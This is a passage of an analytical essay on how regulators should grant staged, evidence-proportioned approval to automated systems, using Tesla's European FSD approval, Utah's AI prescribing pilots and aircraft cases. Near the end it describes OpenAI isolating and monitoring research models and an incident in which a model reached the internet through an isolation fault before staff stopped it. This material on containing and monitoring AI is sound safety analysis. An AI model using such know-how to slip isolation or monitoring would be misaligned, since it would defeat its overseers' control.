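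The same study contains the strongest reason to discount the system's record of zero collisions. Trained Tesla staff also drove 1.95 million miles manually in Europe to collect training data, and they had no collisions either. Ordinary owners would have had about 2.3 collisions on average on those roads, with only a 10 per cent chance of having none. The staff therefore seem to be safer than ordinary drivers, and the system's clean record may be due as much to them as to the software.

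### A needed intervention every ten kilometres

In Study 7, safety drivers repeatedly ran the system on one fixed route in each of six European cities. Each encounter with a feature such as a crossing or a roundabout counted as a test. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests, a pass rate above 99 per cent and no safety-critical events. Tesla had not trained the system on these routes, which is a good precaution against data leakage.

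A test counts as a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The table of results contains 2,267 failures, including 846 at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs. The route lengths and the number of runs imply about 22,900 km of driving in total, so there was one failure about every 10 km, or every 20 minutes. (The number of separate interventions would be smaller if one intervention could fail several tests.)

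Tesla chose the routes because they were hard, so ordinary driving should need fewer interventions. But the absence of safety-critical events depended on trained drivers stepping in when necessary. If ordinary owners on the same routes missed one needed intervention in a hundred, a mistake would go uncorrected about every 1,000 km. Most of these mistakes would end harmlessly, but the test cannot measure how many.

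The test encounters are also not all independent. In one group of daytime runs, apparently from a single city, drivers had to intervene in 26 of 113 encounters with motorway exits. In another, they had to intervene in 58 of 291 encounters with bus lanes that the car had to stay out of. The system probably made the same mistake at the same place many times. Tesla's confidence intervals treat each encounter as a separate sample, so they are too narrow for predicting how the system will perform on new streets.

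### Emergency braking as a surrogate

Because European crashes are too few to compare, Tesla relies heavily on surrogate outcomes such as emergency braking, hard cornering and use of the horn. In both regions, most of these look better with the system in use. On European motorways, for example, automatic emergency braking activated 92 per cent less often per mile than in manually driven Teslas.

Tesla has counts of both emergency braking activations and crashes in North America, so the two can be compared there. There was one major collision for every 369 activations in manual driving, and one for every 177 with the system. The system therefore had about twice as many major collisions per activation, and its rate was higher in every road class. This means an 80 per cent fall in activations cannot be read as an 80 per cent fall in crashes. A possible reason is that the system brakes early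 in easy cases and leaves only the difficult ones to emergency braking.

The European result is also mixed. On local access roads, the system had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, slightly more per mile than manual drivers. The estimate is imprecise, as Tesla points out, but it shows no benefit on the roads where cars most often share space with pedestrians and cyclists.

To support the request to let the system exceed the detected speed limit, Tesla examined 708 random moments when it was doing so. In 98 per cent of the cases it analysed, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. But Tesla selected only moments when another vehicle was nearby and moving in the same direction, so the study is reasonable evidence about speeding in traffic but not about what the system does on an empty road.

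### Compared with the rule itself

For hands-free lane changes, the natural comparator under Article 39 is an approved system that makes drivers hold the wheel. The dossier instead compares Tesla's system only with manual driving, with and without active safety features.

The missing comparator may matter less than it seems. ETSC's April letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), argues that research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than mandatory technologies such as emergency braking already do. If so, a car with an approved assistance system is about as safe as the same car driven manually, and manual driving is a fair substitute for the comparator. ETSC's objection to the claimed benefit therefore lends some support to Tesla's choice of baseline.

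Tesla's request for an exemption that lets the system start manoeuvres when the driver seems inattentive needs more specific evidence. Tesla reports that the system warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of 513 million North American lane changes, and treats this as a sign that drivers pay attention. But the exemption concerns that 2.5 per cent, which is about 13 million lane changes, and the dossier doesn't give their collision rate. Comparing it with the rate for lane changes without a warning would test the exemption directly.

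### The driver as the main safeguard

Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's "primary means of risk management". The new hazard is that drivers may pay less attention as the software improves, as in the earlier model of supervised driving. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues this at length.

Tesla offers some evidence that the system does not make drivers less attentive. Its driver monitoring detected one-third as many fatigue events per mile on North American motorways with the system as without it. In Europe, 92 per cent of its engineering drivers made at least one relevant glance before a lane change to the right with the system on, compared with 81 per cent in manual driving. However, a look at the car's screen counted as a relevant glance, and results from trained staff cannot show how owners behave after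 six months. The fatigue result would be more convincing if Tesla had shown that the monitoring detects tiredness equally well with the system on and off.

The dossier also does not measure how quickly a driver can take back control. Traficom observed that a hands-free driver must first reach for a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the traffic. It was particularly concerned about sudden mistakes on slippery roads and about overtaking on winding roads with poor visibility.

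Traficom's overall view was nevertheless positive. It did not dispute the claimed safety benefits, and said that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. It doubted whether a human could correct the system's mistakes.

### What RDW did

RDW says it tested the system as well as reviewing Tesla's documents. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, reports more than 1,000 test runs with the authority's own equipment and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed the statistical analysis. According to Tesla's dossier, an audit with RDW lasting several months checked the crash data for duplicates and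 for collisions attributed to the wrong type of driving.

RDW's review was a more serious effort than the reviews that failed in the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases. After approval, RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

Testing on this scale can expose bad behaviour but cannot establish a crash rate. Even at an average of 50 km/h, 3,000 hours would cover only 150,000 km. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. If that driving included no relevant collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate would be one per 600,000 km (about 373,000 miles), still well above the rate for ordinary European Tesla drivers.

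RDW has not published the results of its tests, so outsiders know that there were over 1,000 runs but not how many the system failed. Its stated reason is that the information manufacturers share with it is commercially sensitive. That may justify withholding Tesla's raw data, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the number of passes and failures in RDW's own tests.

RDW's conclusion has also changed. In April, it said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said "at least as safe as". The later wording is closer to the legal test and easier to defend, but RDW did not explain the change. In June, RDW described comparing test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. This does not directly compare the system with other makers' assistance systems, though RDW may have other evidence for that part of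 the claim.

### Twenty-four million kilometres

In the same June statement, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". Zero incidents in that distance gives an upper bound on the incident rate of one per 8 million km. How reassuring this is depends on which incidents RDW counts as relevant.

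At the dossier's average European rates, manually driven Teslas would have had about four major and 13 minor collisions over 24 million km. If "relevant" includes every airbag crash, a record of zero would be good evidence that the system and its Dutch drivers together crash less often than European owners driving manually, because manual driving would produce such a record only about one time in 70. The difference could still partly reflect where and when drivers use the system.

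If "relevant" also includes minor collisions, the claim is hard to believe. Even at the system's own North American rates, which are lower than those of manual drivers there, one would expect about 12 collisions of both kinds. The chance of none would be less than 1 in 100,000. So either the European version is far better than the American one, or RDW's term leaves out ordinary collisions. The second seems much more likely. For example, RDW may count only incidents it attributes to the system.

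If the term covers only deaths, the statement contains almost no information, because at the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 85 per cent of fleets would cover this distance without a death.

RDW also does not specify whether the 24 million km covers all driving or only driving with the system switched on. The average of 600 km per car in about two months suggests that it covers only driving with the system on, or that many owners received the system late. If the figure includes manual driving, the system was on for fewer kilometres and the bound is weaker.

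### The council's questions

ETSC sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. The table groups the questions and compares them with RDW's public statements and the dossier. RDW does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply.

| Question | Public answer so far |
|---|---|
| What shows a benefit beyond mandatory crash-avoidance systems? | RDW compared test cars with recent Teslas, but has not published the results. |
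| How does the car check that hands are free, and how fast do drivers react? | Sensors monitor eyes and hands. No reaction times. |
| Did tests cover other member states, and night driving? | Tesla reports driving in several countries. RDW has not said where it tested, or whether it did so at night. |
| Which parts of Regulation 171 still apply? | Tesla lists five requested exemptions. RDW says that the system meets the applicable requirements. |
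| How does RDW monitor the system in service? | Monthly reports, with further investigation or measures if needed. |
| How did RDW deal with faults under investigation in the United States? | The two versions are not comparable. Nothing specific on the faults. |
| How did RDW assess overreliance over weeks and months? | Strict driver monitoring. No long-term results. |

The American investigations concern cars that run red lights and cars that fail to warn the driver when glare or something else degrades the cameras. These are specific defeaters, and the difference between the American and European software only partly answers them, because RDW has not shown that the European version is free of the same faults. The dossier reports 846 failures at traffic lights. Tesla does not break them down by cause, so they do not establish that the European version shares the faults, but they make the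 possibility harder to dismiss.

If RDW discounts American faults because the two versions differ so much, it should also give little weight to American crash rates as evidence of the system's safety. A regulator could defend using the crash rates but not the faults, but it would have to explain which parts of the software the versions share.

In a letter on 12 June, ETSC (2026) urged ministers in other member states to wait for public answers and for safety evidence from Dutch roads. It said Dutch drivers had filmed the system crossing solid lane lines, and asked who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no independent body for this. According to ETSC (2026), RDW told a working group on 1 July that if something happened in a country that had recognised the approval, it would discuss it with that country's authorities. ETSC (2026) also reports that Denmark's motoring association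 found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

ETSC has long opposed hands-free assistance, and it does not show that the system is dangerous. Its questions are still good, because most are factual and RDW or Tesla could answer them without revealing how the software works.

### What outsiders can judge

Tesla published enough for outsiders to recalculate its main results and catch errors, which NHTSA did not do with the Autosteer figure in 2017. Tesla writes that its North American system outperforms European manual driving on every road class, but its table shows equal rates on motorways. It also counts six of eight comparisons with European drivers as statistically significant, while the table shows five. These errors are small, but both favour the applicant, and they remained in the published version despite a long audit.

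Outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla recorded every collision, how the system performed in RDW's tests or what conditions RDW attached to each exemption. The published evidence does not establish equivalent safety on European roads. RDW may have good answers, though, so the public record does not show that the approval was wrong.

RDW probably already has the data for a better test. A reasonable test of whether the system halves major and minor collisions combined needs enough driving to produce about 20 collisions at the manual rate, as in the helicopter trial earlier. At the dossier's European rates, that is about 27 million km, which the Dutch fleet must have passed during the summer. Testing airbag crashes alone would take about 113 million km. The fleet would reach that by early 2027 at the pace of the first two months, and sooner if the other countries' data count. Anyone could run the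 test with a monthly table of kilometres driven with the system and all collisions, broken down by road class, with collisions involving pedestrians and cyclists listed separately.

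## Sizing the credit to the evidence

If the evidence supports only part of what an applicant wants, a regulator in RDW's position can grant that part instead of approving the system for every road or refusing it. The table shows five choices for the helicopter company, which wants to develop its collision warning to a less demanding standard.

| Form of credit | What the company gets | Evidence it suits |
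|---|---|---|
| None | No relaxation: the software must meet the full standard | A premise has failed, or nobody has tested it |
| Narrow conditions | The lower standard, for daytime flights over farmland | Good results in a few conditions |
| Human check | The lower standard, for flights with a second crew member on lookout | The system's mistakes are ones a person can catch in time |
| Staged | The lower standard for 20 helicopters, then for more as flight hours build up | A promising but short record, and harm that is limited and easy to see |
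| Full, but withdrawable | The lower standard for every helicopter, unless events reach a stated trigger | Support for all six premises |

A safety case should credit a human check only for the mistakes it catches. Suppose a medical AI makes a serious error in 2 per cent of prescriptions. A physician who catches nine in ten of these errors cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent, but one who skims hundreds of prescriptions a day and catches three in ten leaves it at 1.4 per cent. In November, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that is meant to exclude the second kind of review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it.

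Credit that reduces development work is harder to take back than permission to operate. A regulator can suspend use of the helicopter warning in a day, but the company would need months or years to redo the work it skipped. That is a reason to grant such credit later than permission for a limited trial.

### The case for approving early

Caution can also lead to deaths, and in *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate how many for driverless cars. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* says they compared these policies in 500 scenarios, which varied in their assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement. According to the results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing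 autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", and in the long term in every combination explored.

The argument has four premises.

1. The system is already safer than what it replaces.
2. People use it in place of the more dangerous alternative.
3. It improves faster in public use than it would in testing.
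4. Early accidents do not set it back for long.

If all four are true, each year of waiting costs lives.

The comparison assumes its first premise, that the car is 10 per cent safer, but a regulator has to establish it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20 per cent safer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it from deaths. By the same method, a car 10 per cent safer would need about 51 billion miles, which would take about 245 years at Waymo's four million miles a week. Using injuries instead of deaths cuts that to about three and a half years. In practice, a rule to release cars once they are 10 per cent safer would therefore rely on somebody's belief that they are.

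The second premise fails if the system adds activity or replaces something already safe. A co-founder of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients who do not take their medication account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure measures the problem, but the AI can prevent one of those deaths only if the patient would otherwise have gone without a drug and the renewal is correct.

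Most of the benefit depends on the third premise. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to a speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles, cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers would prevent about 350 deaths a year, and cars 90 per cent safer would prevent about 3,170. If early use brings the better cars forward by even one year, the gain from having them sooner is much larger than the initial gain.

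The same arithmetic would justify releasing cars that are 10 per cent *worse* than human drivers. Three years of them would cause about 1,060 extra deaths, a third of the number of lives that one extra year of the better cars would save. Few people would accept that trade openly, since those killed in the first three years never agreed to it. The trade may also be unnecessary. If a company can learn nearly as much from 1 per cent of the country's miles as from 10 per cent, the smaller release would bring most of the improvement with a tenth of the risk.

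The first and third premises are also in tension, because the faster the software changes, the less evidence its past miles provide about the version now on the road.

The history of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, bears on the fourth premise. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The accident contributed to the end of Cruise's programme but did not stop the technology, since its competitor Waymo kept expanding.

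### Why the applicant should carry the burden of proof

The applicant holds the data, earns the profit and can usually produce more evidence at less cost than anyone else. A regulator that approves merely promising systems removes a company's main reason to find out more. The people exposed to a mistake, such as the pilot of another aircraft or a cyclist beside a car, often have no say.

A low standard of evidence also changes which systems a regulator approves. Suppose three in ten applicants have a system that is safer than what it would replace, and the regulator approves 80 per cent of those systems and 20 per cent of the rest. Then 37 per cent of approved systems are no safer than what they replace. If requiring stronger evidence cuts the approval rate for systems that are no safer from 20 to 5 per cent, that share falls to 13 per cent.

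Some critics think even a modest credit needs more proof. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, acknowledges that refilling a stable prescription may seem like a small step, but calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

A burden of proof that nobody can meet without first operating the system amounts to a ban. Kalra and Groves are right that banning a good system harms people, even if nobody can identify them. The regulator should keep the burden on the applicant but make it proportional to the exposure requested. A company that seeks approval for 20 helicopters should have to prove much less than one that seeks it for the whole fleet.

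### A staged rule

Suppose a driverless car has covered ten million miles without injuring anyone. The 95 per cent upper bound on its injury rate is 3 ÷ 10 million, or 0.3 per million miles. If the regulator caps the next stage at another ten million miles, the expected number of injuries in that stage is no more than three, even at the bound. In general,

cap on next stage = injuries the regulator will risk ÷ upper bound.

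| Miles so far | Injuries so far | Upper bound per million miles | Cap on next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0.30 | 10 million miles |
| 20 million | 0 | 0.15 | 20 million miles |
| 40 million | 0 | 0.075 | 40 million miles |
| 40 million | 1 | 0.119 | 25 million miles |
| 40 million | 2 | 0.157 | 19 million miles |

The cap doubles after each stage without an injury. One injury cuts the next cap by 37 per cent, but the company can report it without losing the programme.

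The bound carries over only if the next stage resembles the last. Ten million miles driven in Phoenix should not count in full toward approval in a city with snow. The regulator should either restart the count there or give partial credit for the Phoenix miles. A major software update also raises the question of how much earlier mileage to count.

A fixed budget of three injuries would hold back good systems if it were permanent. Suppose a car injures people half as often as American drivers, who caused 0.77 reported injuries per million miles in Kalra and Paddock's data. As its record grows, its cap would settle at about 7.8 million miles a stage, a distance over which human drivers would injure six people. The regulator should therefore drop the fixed budget once the upper bound on the car's injury rate is below the human rate. This car would reach that point after about 16 million miles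 if injuries occurred at the expected rate. The evidence on deaths would still be thin, because 16 million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate 17 times that of human drivers.

The method also works badly for rare and severe harm. After 500,000 hours without a collision, the upper bound for the helicopter warning is six collisions per million hours. If the regulator accepts at most 0.1 expected collisions per stage, the next stage can last only about 16,700 hours, and each collision-free stage lengthens the record by just 3 per cent. The regulator therefore has to rely mainly on flight tests and development work for such harms, since waiting for accidents is slow and unacceptable.

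### How existing arrangements set the stages

Utah loosens physicians' control of a prescribing AI as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health chooses acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one after it is issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

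If the first 100 patients produce no serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 per cent, and after 500 it is 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 500. That uncertainty is probably tolerable for acne treatments. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression, and has longer stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Even after 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about one in 400.

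A patient count measures only exposure, so a staged scheme also needs a limit on errors. If physicians correct 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching the 101st patient does not justify relaxing oversight. The weekly sample also needs a minimum size. If 1 per cent of records contain an error, a sample of 20 records a week has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one error in any given week and an 87 per cent chance over ten weeks.

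The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits what the credit means. It lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it, disclaims any endorsement of the technology, and preserves other legal remedies for people who are physically harmed. Utah has also brought in outside evaluators for its new health pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

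The FAA sets its stages by how much harm a failure could do. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it commits to working incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses and learning from them. The small network that recommends a cruising altitude fits this plan. This approach limits the harm from early mistakes, but success with a low-stakes system is little evidence that the same methods are good enough for flight controls.

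The UN's rules for driverless vehicles rest on a safety case. They set no numerical stages and, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, no single performance figure. Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. After the regulation was adopted in June, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would take effect in about a month. The British government expects early 2027, which fits the UN's procedure better because countries have six months to object. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

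Britain considered a numerical safety standard, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of its draft safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives good reasons: trials are too small to test such a target before approval, crash rates vary by road and place, and some police forces' records are unreliable. The department would instead judge whether a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

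The draft assumes vehicles that behave this way will crash no more often than such drivers. But good behaviour is a surrogate outcome, and a car could drive smoothly and legally through every test and still fail in a rare situation. There is too little data to support a number before approval, but the minister could still use one afterwards. The minister must publish a report on the fleet's performance every year, and could state now what rate would prompt a restriction.

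The draft also addresses weak benefit claims. Comparisons must be with sober, attentive, law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances. Vehicles should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which would stop a company from offsetting harm to cyclists with benefits to motorists. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the full regime is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

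OpenAI applies stages to its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

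OpenAI reviews the safety of a model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold release. During research it relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it gives the model's alignment little credit until testing supports more. The weakness is that OpenAI is both applicant and review body. An internal advisory group reviews decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but neither has a regulator's independence.

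### Triggers and reports

When a regulator grants the credit, it can also set the number of accidents that will trigger a pause. If it waits until accidents happen to decide how many are too many, it will decide under pressure from the company and its customers. Suppose it expects one injury per ten million miles and requires a pause if four occur within that distance. A system that performs as expected would reach four only about 2 per cent of the time, whereas one with six times the expected rate would do so 85 per cent of the time. The company should then have to show why the system may resume.

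Some triggers should not depend on injuries. California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered a closed work zone, although Waymo reported no collision. A regulator could list such events in advance, along with undisclosed software changes and missed reports.

Staff also need a way to act quickly on a trigger. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a fault in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this excludes the time needed to decide to give the order.

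Reports have to arrive before the next stage is over. The Dutch Tesla fleet drove about 7.5 million miles a month at first, so the monthly reports that RDW requires would be just frequent enough for a stage capped at ten million miles. Waymo's fleet would pass that cap in under three weeks, so it would need to report more often.

The staged rule gives a company a reason to hide injuries, since each one shrinks the next cap. If a wider approval is worth $50 million and investigators discover one in five concealed injuries, a fine would have to exceed $250 million to make concealment unprofitable. Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report about its 2023 accident, and paid $500,000. Losing its permits was a far greater penalty, which suggests that regulators should make the credit depend on honest reporting. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further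 and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information.

Companies that correct an honest error promptly should face much milder consequences. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a miscount after approval has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

### Whether regulators take credit back

Regulators do withdraw approvals, but a product's popularity seems to make them slower. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 on the day of the second battery failure, when airlines had only about 50 of them. The 737 MAX was a much bigger programme. After its first crash in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. According to a document released by the House transportation committee, an FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash came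 less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the fleet only after regulators in China and Europe had done so. A preset limit on expected crashes would have forced the agency either to act in December or to explain why it had not.

Drug approval is a closer parallel to staged credit. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate outcome and on the condition that the company run a larger trial. In 2019 that trial showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now allows the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before approval.

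Regulators often restrict or modify a popular product instead of withdrawing it. In 2023, NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, but it fixed them with a software update and drivers kept the feature. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's programme, the state's first prescribing pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah has not withdrawn the pilot, which was still running in its seventh month, and the state approved more pilots in October. The board may have been wrong, so this does not prove a failure to act, but it shows that an expert objection does not automatically end a credit.

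These cases suggest that a regulator deciding how much credit to grant should not rely heavily on being able to withdraw it later, although a few prominent cases cannot show how often undeserved credit survives. An expiry date helps because the credit ends unless the company makes its case again. Utah's 12-month term works this way, but renewal can become routine once thousands of patients depend on a service.

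### Publishing the reasons

The first regulator to judge a new kind of system can set a precedent for the next. It should publish the claim it accepted, the comparator, the exposure, the upper bound, any defeaters it left open, the conditions it set and what would have changed its decision. If it announces only that the system passed, later applicants can cite the result without showing that their evidence is as good.

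The regulator should also publicly explain why it refused or reduced credit. If only approvals are public, the next regulator will not learn what evidence was insufficient.

Publishing the reasons at the start also lets others check them later. If a regulator writes "we expect no more than three injuries in the next ten million miles", that prediction can be recorded alongside the applicant's scored forecasts. After several such decisions, the regulator would have some idea of how well calibrated it is, including whether it tends to grant too much or too little credit.
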